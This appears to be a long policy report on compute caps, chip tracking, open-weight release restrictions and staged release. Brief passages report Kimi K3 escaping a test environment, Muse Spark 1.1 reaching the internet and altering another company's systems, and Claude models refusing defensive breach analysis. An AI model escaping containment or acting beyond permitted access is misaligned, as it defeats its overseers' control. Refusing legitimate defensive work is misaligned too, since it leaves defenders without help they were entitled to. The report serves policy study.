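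The United States and China would also have to trust each other's registers. Under the draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a request for a "challenge inspection", up to 20 times a year. But the executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft could remove this veto by letting an inspection go ahead unless the whole council objects.

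### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips use. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit total production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. China's growing chip industry is the main complication.

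Chips could also help verify their own location. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance between them. Ansari rates the software version as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Versions that resist serious tampering still need research.

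### Telling training from ordinary use

The agreement lets people keep using existing models, so inspectors must tell whether a registered cluster is running a finished model or training a new one. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. Slower cables between chips can therefore prevent large training runs while still letting people use existing models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match.

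Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Ansari reports that classifiers using data on power, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But these results come from settings where operators had nothing to hide. A cap would encourage operators to disguise training, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against that.

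Having each chip count its own operations and report them securely would be more reliable. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Scher and colleagues think governments could instead refit chips they already track within one or two years once the mechanism exists.

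Until then, the agreement depends on on-site inspectors. If they can't be sure what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off. This fallback needs no new technology, but it would make the cap much more expensive because it would also stop permitted use. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors work on this principle, with more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

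### How algorithmic progress erodes a cap

Even perfect enforcement would not keep a fixed cap equally strict while algorithmic progress continues. Suppose that a dangerous ability today requires a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of r each year, a legal run will be enough after:

years = ln(500) ÷ ln(r)

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, reports that published estimates of r range from 3 to 60. The table adds a middle value of 16. Its last column shows how soon a single H100 could do what takes 16 H100s today. At that point, governments would have to register individual chips to keep the same protection.

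| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 16× | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 8 months |

The estimates differ so much largely because they measure different things. The 3× figure is based on how well models predict text, and mostly reflects better designs and methods in pre-training. Much higher figures compare how much compute earlier and later models needed to reach the same score on tests of ability, so they also include gains from better data, post-training and distillation from stronger models. Some of these gains only shift compute from training to use, as when a model reasons at length before answering. Developers can also train for the kinds of question that appear in well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

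The higher figures are probably more relevant to a cap, since the danger is that someone legally reaches an existing ability by any means. However, all the estimates come from a period without a cap. If nobody could train larger models, developers would have no newer, stronger models to distil from and could run fewer large experiments. Progress would probably slow, though nobody knows by how much.

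Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. A yearly review of the cap could keep up with a steady 3× but could easily come too late after such a jump.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that would erode the cap. Their agreement would cover research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

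Governments would enforce this by tracking people. They could interview researchers, monitor where they work, place auditors in some organisations, and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret programme, but a few people working on an unusual idea with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

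The agreement also raises serious legal problems, because it would forbid people to publish or teach banned research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. But its constitutionality remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could rule. A statute that restricted AI research would face the same free-speech challenge and affect far more people.

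Barnett thinks that without some restrictions on research, a compute cap would hold back AI for no more than a few months. He adds that monitoring researchers would help much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Running models, distillation and scattered training

If a legally trained model could become dangerous by working longer on each problem, inspectors would have to examine what people were using models for. Barnett notes that very heavy use may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor, which would reduce the problem.

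The problem becomes much worse if someone has already trained a dangerous model. Barnett says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A 16-chip registration threshold could miss a cluster that small. A government also could not prove to a rival that it had deleted the model, because training normally produces many copies and the weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. The agreement assumes that existing models are safe to keep using, but that assumption dates from 2025, so anyone adopting the plan now would have to check it again.

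Distillation is a weakness of the agreement because models above the cap stay in use, and developers could train smaller models on their outputs. Inspectors could catch this in runs that need approval, but not in runs below 10^22 FLOP. Below that threshold, a developer could train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without telling anyone. That is a small model by today's standards, but algorithmic progress will make models of that size more capable.

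Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, which weakens any rule based on the size of a single cluster. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. A model of that size would need nearly 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, so these runs don't show that anyone can yet break the cap this way. The draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work together, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the registration threshold or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each of these would make the regime more intrusive.

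### National and international caps

A country enforcing a cap alone could avoid the hardest diplomatic problems, such as asking a rival to open military sites. It could require reports from its own cloud companies, inspect data centres under domestic law and prosecute offenders. But it would have to cover training that its companies do on chips rented abroad.

An American pause would bring little benefit if other countries carried on. Scher and colleagues expect it to gain six months, which is close to Finke's estimate of the American lead, about seven months. These are estimates of how long the lead would last, not of when anyone would build a catastrophically dangerous model. After the six months, the frontier would advance at the speed of Chinese companies, perhaps more slowly than before because they would have no new American models to learn from. If a catastrophically dangerous model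 were still years away, the pause might mostly change who built it first.

An agreement between the United States and China would last longer, but Scher and colleagues think that without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They would let members buy AI chips and chip-making machines under supervision, and deny both to outsiders. Sanctions and visa bans would come next. As a last resort, their agreement would authorise cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres, against both members and non-members.

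Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but states outside the agreement would not. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous and might itself cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out.

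They don't expect governments to accept all this at once. Their staged plan begins with joint declarations and shared information, continues with advance notice of large training runs, and leaves binding limits until later. A national cap could fit this plan because it would give one government practice in measuring and inspecting before it negotiated with others.

### When to lift the cap

Finke treats ending a cap as raising its limit in steps. He judges possible conditions for each increase mainly by how accurately they track the danger, whether everyone can verify them and how much freedom they leave governments. These aims conflict. Conditions based on progress in safety research and in society's preparations track the danger far better than a fixed end date does, but governments would find it harder to agree on whether they had been met.

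Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions based on progress, such as years of success in research on controlling AI and expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, but they leave the details open. More precise conditions can fail in other ways. In one of Finke's examples, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the limit had depended on the original test, governments would have raised it too early.

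Counting AI accidents is no better, because a group that wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately. A period with few accidents while models are restricted would also be little evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

Finke would give his proposed organisation five years to work out better conditions. If governments could not agree on any, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Deadlock would therefore make the cap more likely to end. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and the United States and China would both have to consent to any lasting change, so deadlock would keep the cap in place. The better default depends mainly on whether a drafter is more worried about lifting the cap too early or about never being able to lift it.

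A limit fixed for five years would also become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the term would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. The organisation would therefore need authority to lower the limit as well as to propose conditions for raising it.

The two plans also differ sharply on withdrawal. Finke would ask for only four months' notice, while Scher and colleagues require twelve. During those twelve months, the departing country must give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. That would prevent a sudden race, but a great power seems very unlikely to comply.

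### Whether governments can wait

Barnett argues that governments are losing the option to decide on a cap later. He lists fifteen ways they could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts these by how easily governments could recover. He considers states' refusal to accept inspections and AI companies' political influence reversible. The spread of chips and of methods for distributed training would be difficult to undo, and he considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

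Ansari reaches a similar view from the engineering side. The technology that treaty inspectors most need is also the least developed, and building and distributing it would take about as long as a few companies are likely to keep dominating chip production.

Barnett admits that nobody can say where the points of no return are, so he gives no date by which a government must act. He works at MIRI, which favours a halt, but his proposals stop well short of a cap. He would have governments track existing chips, require secure location checks on new ones, keep chip-making concentrated in few countries and pay for research on monitoring. He would also have them encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of owning chips.

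Barnett describes the costs as relatively small. That seems right for research and for a register of large clusters, but it is less clear for the other measures. Location checks could push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, and steering customers to a few cloud companies would give those companies even more market power. A legislature undecided about a cap could reasonably begin with the register, since export controls and a licensing system would need much of the same information.

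## Restricting the release of open-weight models

The compute cap that Scher and colleagues propose would leave dozens of powerful open-weight models in use. A restriction on open-weight release is meant to stop developers from releasing the next dangerous one. It governs only whether a developer may publish a model's weights, and does not limit training or internal use.

### Four rules that people call a ban

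Politicians and companies have used the word "ban" for at least four rules. They bind different people and would stop different attackers.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Which attacker it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| No publication of any weights | Every developer in the country, including universities and start-ups | Someone who needs a new domestic model and cannot get a foreign equivalent |
| No publication above a danger threshold | The few developers whose models reach it | The same person, but only where the model would make a real difference to an attack |
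| No use of foreign models by domestic firms | Businesses and public bodies that use the models | A foreign state that has hidden a fault in a model; hardly anyone who downloads a model to attack others |
| Staged release | Developers of advanced models, for a limited time | Someone who needs the model before defenders have prepared |

A ban on publishing any weights is the simplest restriction to write, but also the hardest to defend. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, and that even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times the size of others. Nearly all of these models are too weak to matter for catastrophic risk, but the ban would cover them too. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts open-source providers of general-purpose models from certain duties unless the model poses systemic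 risk (Cooley, *Unlocking the Weights*, 2026).

A danger threshold would leave harmless models unrestricted, but it has to be based on what testers find a model can do, because training compute is a poor measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148.2 after about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The closed model Grok 4 scored 147.4, though Epoch speculatively estimates that its training used 86 times as much compute. A threshold at the EU's 10^25 FLOP would have missed Kimi K2.5 and two other strong Chinese models of that winter, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7.

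Banning domestic firms from using foreign models is different from restricting a model's release, although it caused most of the argument in 2026. Such a ban can keep a sabotaged model out of a ministry or a power company and reduce dependence on a rival country. It does little to prevent misuse, because criminals can still download the models.

Governments could also treat publishing a model's weights as an export. An article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check who was downloading the model, which would end open access, and that people inside the country could still misuse it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they release them.

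### The case for restriction

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up its filters, its monitoring and the option of withdrawing the model. Refusals trained into the weights don't make up for these losses, however well they resist jailbreaks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, gave this warning when it published tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

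*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, mentions thousands of modified models on Hugging Face whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms add little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

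For some years this argument was mainly about future misuse. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. That remains true of catastrophes, but lesser misuse is now well documented. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Criminals and spies use closed models too, but Anthropic could close the accounts of the group that misused Claude.

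The restriction does much less to prevent loss of control, which can happen inside the developer's own company, but publishing the weights does make the problem harder to correct. Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large model, broke out of a test environment at UK AISI, though it did not attack anyone else's systems. A developer that finds such a tendency in a closed model can retrain or withdraw it, but existing copies of open weights keep running unchanged.

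### The case against restriction

Organisations that download a model can run it without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it staying the same. A hospital or a law firm may value this more than having the best model. Local models also work where a connection is slow or unreliable. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, for which a delay of a few tens of milliseconds can be too long. Researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model, and UK AISI says some of its safety research depends on them.

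Open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, one of UK AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers benefit from the same lower prices. In a survey of start-up founders cited by the Atlantic Council, nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*.

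The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from the Hugging Face breach. To work out how the intruders had got in, the company first tried two Claude models. According to Brookings, these refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then ran a version of GLM-5.2 and got useful results. A closed developer could loosen its safeguards for verified defenders, and Anthropic already gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. But a company under attack may not have applied for such access in advance.

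Finally, Brookings warns that if a handful of companies control all capable models, they will gain economic and political power, including influence over the rules meant to restrain them. It adds that penalising American open models would let other countries lead in open AI. Another article in Just Security predicts that governments, universities and start-ups abroad would build on Chinese models instead.

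Most of these benefits come from models well below any plausible danger threshold. A customer service agent, for example, does not need advanced hacking skills. Price, privacy and local use are therefore strong arguments against a total ban or a ban on foreign models, but weak arguments against restricting only models above a high threshold. The arguments about defence and concentrated power are stronger objections to such a threshold because they concern the most capable models.

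### Marginal risk

Defenders of open release often ask for a test of marginal risk, which is the harm a release would add to what attackers can already do with closed models, earlier open models and ordinary tools such as search engines and hacking software:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are published − expected harm if they are not

Suppose attackers would carry out 100 successful break-ins a year with existing tools, and 103 if a new model were released. The marginal risk of the release is the three additional break-ins, even if attackers used the model in 60 of the 103. Counting all the crimes that involved a model can therefore greatly overstate the harm caused by its release.

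OpenAI applied a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Testing the altered model was the right approach, because a determined attacker would remove the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues object that the comparison is "based on a moving target" and had no outside oversight. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

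Letting every release become part of the baseline for the next is a serious defect, because many small increases in harm can add up to a large one. A rule that allowed increases of up to 10% would permit ten releases in a row that each added 9%, which together would multiply the harm by 1.09^10, or about 2.4. Drafters can prevent this by measuring from a fixed date or by setting an absolute limit on what a published model may be able to do.

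The risk added by an open release depends on which models are already available. Publishing weights equivalent to an existing closed model still adds real risk if the closed model's filters, logs and user bans work even moderately well. But blocking an open model protects hardly anybody when an equivalent one is already on thousands of computers. This is common because several competing companies release the leading open models, so the effect of a restriction depends heavily on its timing.

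### How far open models lag behind

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. The results vary with the skill measured and the test used.

| Who measured, and what | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | Best available | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | About 4 months |
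| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nearly 7 months; more than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general figure is an average over many models. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored nearly 8 points higher, which is also the average gap Epoch AI reports. The scores are imprecise, and the uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 overlap. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

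UK AISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber abilities in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with some technical background to problems for experts, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these as the best closed models of February 2026. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. UK AISI trusts this comparison less because it had fewer such networks, and they lacked the active defenders a real attacker would face. For models released between January and September 2025, it had found that open models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months, so the gap seemed to be closing.

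The gap between open and closed models may since have stopped narrowing. In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, though it cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI but fell far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a longer lag of 6 to 7 months, which also suggests that the gap is no longer narrowing, though its test differs from UK AISI's.

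A model behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How much time a national ban could buy

The lag limits what one country can gain by forbidding its own developers to publish. Let L be the number of months by which the best foreign open models trail the closed frontier, and D the number of months by which the best domestic ones would trail it without a ban. Attackers can use whichever arrives first, so:

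delay gained = L − D, or zero if D is larger than L

| Domestic weights would appear | Delay if foreign models lag by 4 months | Delay if they lag by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the closed frontier | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months behind it | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months behind it | None | 1 month |
| 8 months behind it | None | None |

The United States was in the bottom part of this table in mid-2026 because the leading open-weight models were Chinese. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world when it came out. An American ban on publishing open weights would have barely delayed attackers at that time. It would delay them by four to seven months only if an American company intended to publish a model at the frontier, which is the one kind of release such a ban should be designed to stop.

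UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders already have this time without a ban, and a national restriction would only stop domestic companies from shortening it by releasing more capable open-weight models.

Having a few months to prepare is useful in cybersecurity, where a vendor can often write a fix within days and customers install it within weeks or months. It is much less useful against biological weapons, because a country needs years to develop and stockpile vaccines. UK AISI's measurements cover only cyber tasks, so they don't show whether open models trail by the same margin in biology.

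All of this assumes that foreign weights will stay available. MacCarthy (2026) disputes this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He opposes a general ban but would ban models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that attackers would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and that American law can reach both. He thinks a ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where most people would not look for them.

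The largest models support MacCarthy's argument. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, so most people who want to run the model must rent a server. But they can rent one abroad, and over time they become less likely to need one. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. The ban MacCarthy wants would probably deter casual misuse for some months after a release and do little to stop professional criminals or hostile states. He accepts that solving the rest of the problem depends on international cooperation, particularly with China.

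### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in Shanghai in mid-July 2026 and said it would publish the weights at the end of the month. The model performed nearly as well as the best American models on general tasks, at a much lower price. On 20 July, Axios reported that Trump administration officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The options included cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would cut off American access to their technology without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Officials complained mainly that Chinese companies had distilled American models on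 a large scale, and less about catastrophic misuse.

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix more faults in a model they can examine. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to address unlawful copying with targeted laws. OpenAI and Google joined within a day or so, and ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories by 28 July. The list later grew to more than 230, including Amazon.

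Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, a risk he considers the same whether or not the weights are public. He also worries about cyber and biological attacks. He thinks open models may well be riskier there, but wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Instead of a ban, he wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation,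 and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects the opposite, because an attacker might make a weapon quickly from widely available materials while a defence takes years. The letter's comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. Maintainers can fix a bug in a program by publishing a correction for users to install, but people who want to exploit a model's dangerous ability will keep the old copy.

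Everyone in this argument had money at stake.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Against a ban; for testing, chip controls and action on distillation | Sells access to closed models; cheap open models compete with it, some allegedly distilled from its own |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed the letter after first staying out | Earn mainly from closed models but also publish smaller open ones |
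| Nvidia | Signed | Sells chips, and gains when more organisations run their own models |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed, Amazon later | Rent out the servers on which customers run open models |
| Meta | Signed | Publishes open models of its own |
| Start-ups and their investors | Mostly against restrictions | Save money by building on free models |
| Moonshot and Z.ai | Publish their weights | Win foreign users whom they could hardly reach otherwise |

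These interests are a reason to give some statements more weight than others, though they do not prove anybody wrong. Amodei's rejection of a ban goes against his company's short-term advantage, as he notes, but the chip and distillation measures he favours would also hold back its cheapest competitors. The letter's claims about safety suit its signatories, and it includes no measurements to support them. OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published the day before the letter, criticises OpenAI's Dean Ball for arguing that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. OpenAI nonetheless signed the letter within days.

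An article in China's state press, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who saw the plans as a sign that the US feared losing a technological monopoly. They predicted that restrictions would not stop China's progress.

### What has happened since August

The American government has not imposed the ban on open-weight models that the companies feared. By mid-August it had apparently excluded these models from its voluntary safety reviews. MacCarthy thinks the industry's campaign "overshot its mark". Under this arrangement, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 would qualify for review, but its successor, whose weights Meta plans to publish, would not.

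According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation by 15 October. Congress was considering narrower rules. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department and extend it to "derivative models", those substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. That wording would probably cover Composer 2, an American coding model that the company behind Cursor built on a version of Kimi.

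In November Reuters reported another idea, to make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The report, carried by NDTV, describes the plan as a way to "name and shame" without a new restriction. By then the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were all Chinese. These measures are all versions of the rule against using foreign models, and none would stop an attacker from using a model.

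China has moved further towards limiting publication itself. In October its Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict deploying "world-leading" language models overseas. Alibaba then released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. In December DeepSeek said it may stop publishing models that reach the frontier in a risk area unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno (*И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*). The risk areas are cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

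DeepSeek has in effect adopted a danger threshold for itself, but the policy is voluntary and the company judges its own models. Chinese developers also rarely publish safety results; the same article cites a count by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies had them. Still, Chinese restraint could delay the spread of dangerous open models more than any American ban could, because Chinese companies publish the strongest ones. If both countries held back, the lag L would depend on the next-best publisher elsewhere, and nobody has measured how far behind that publisher is.

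New American limits on renting chips may also lengthen the lag. They could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 until the middle of that year, according to Reuters sources cited in Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*.

### Releasing a model in stages

Regulators can also choose options between a closed model and a public download. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should have to show that opening a model is safe. Most models would stay freely available. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank screen applicants for data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the file. Özcan and colleagues accept that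 some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

A staged rule would have the developer widen access to a model in steps. The developer first offers the model from its own servers and watches how people use it. Vetted researchers then get deeper access in a sandbox, selected institutions may then download the weights, and finally the developer publishes them. Before each new step, someone has to decide whether the evidence from the previous one is good enough to proceed.

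Meta's experience shows why the first stage is useful. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed service on 9 July 2026. On 5 August it disclosed that during a cybersecurity test the model had reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Because the model was closed, Meta could still change or withdraw it. If Meta had published the weights on 9 July, people would have had nearly four weeks to copy them. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai took a modest step of this kind by reviewing the model and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

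Restricted downloads are the weakest tier. A verified researcher's copy is as complete as any other, and one thief or careless employee can make it public. If 100 institutions each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With ten institutions it would be about 10%. A sandbox avoids the risk of researchers' copies leaking because the weights never leave the developer's control. However, researchers can do only what the sandbox allows, and the developer has to pay for it. For the most dangerous models, a drafter should probably allow sandboxes and forbid downloads.

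Like a national ban, staged release is useful only until equivalent foreign weights are available. After that, holding back a domestic model adds little safety, and its developer loses users. With today's lag, a country acting alone has at most four to seven months. That may be long enough to fix the software flaws a new model can find, but it will not be long enough to build defences that take years. A model that gave real help with biological weapons would therefore need a lasting restriction and agreement between the countries able to build one.

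### Safeguards inside the weights

Restrictions would matter less if developers could build safeguards that still worked after a model's weights were published. One approach is to make the trained model resist tampering, so that attempts to remove its refusals fail or ruin its other abilities. Another, called unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge after training. Özcan and colleagues describe both as promising but at an early stage. Critics have found that these methods weaken useful abilities or fail against persistent attackers, and nobody yet knows whether unlearning still works after an attacker retrains the model.

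Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it and removing the model's refusals does not expose it. An attacker then has to find correct material and supply it, either through further training or by giving the model documents. Filtering should work best in biology, where an attack depends on specialised facts that a developer can leave out with little effect on ordinary users. It should work less well for hacking, because finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it.

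According to Ding and Anderson, the Chinese company Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot, also Chinese, did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive cyber material from training balances cost and effect well, but that no method can eliminate the risk. It is too early to say how much of these abilities attackers could restore with months of retraining.

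Modular training is newer still. It aims to confine sensitive knowledge to a separable part of the model, so that the developer can keep that part for trusted users and publish the rest. The developer would then not have to train two models, one filtered and one complete. Amodei cites research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer, but he gives no results, and Anthropic has an interest in the method. It may be hard to separate the sensitive knowledge fully, because a model can often work out what it was not taught from related knowledge that remains.

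A law that gave credit for such safeguards would have to require evidence about the altered model as well as the original. Outside experts would get the full weights and a realistic budget to try to restore the dangerous ability, and the safeguard would count only if they failed. Passing would show only that the safeguard resisted the methods known at the time, and people could keep copies of the published model indefinitely and try newer methods on them.

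## Licensing the development of models

A development licence can also cover training and internal use, which a restriction on open weights leaves unrestricted. Governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Anderljung and colleagues contrast licensing with ordinary supervision, in which an authority sets standards and punishes companies that break them. That punishment may come too late if the breach causes a catastrophe. But in 2023 they thought licensing could be too burdensome for the models of the time. They would require a licence only where there is evidence of large-scale danger and milder rules look inadequate.

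### Past and current proposals

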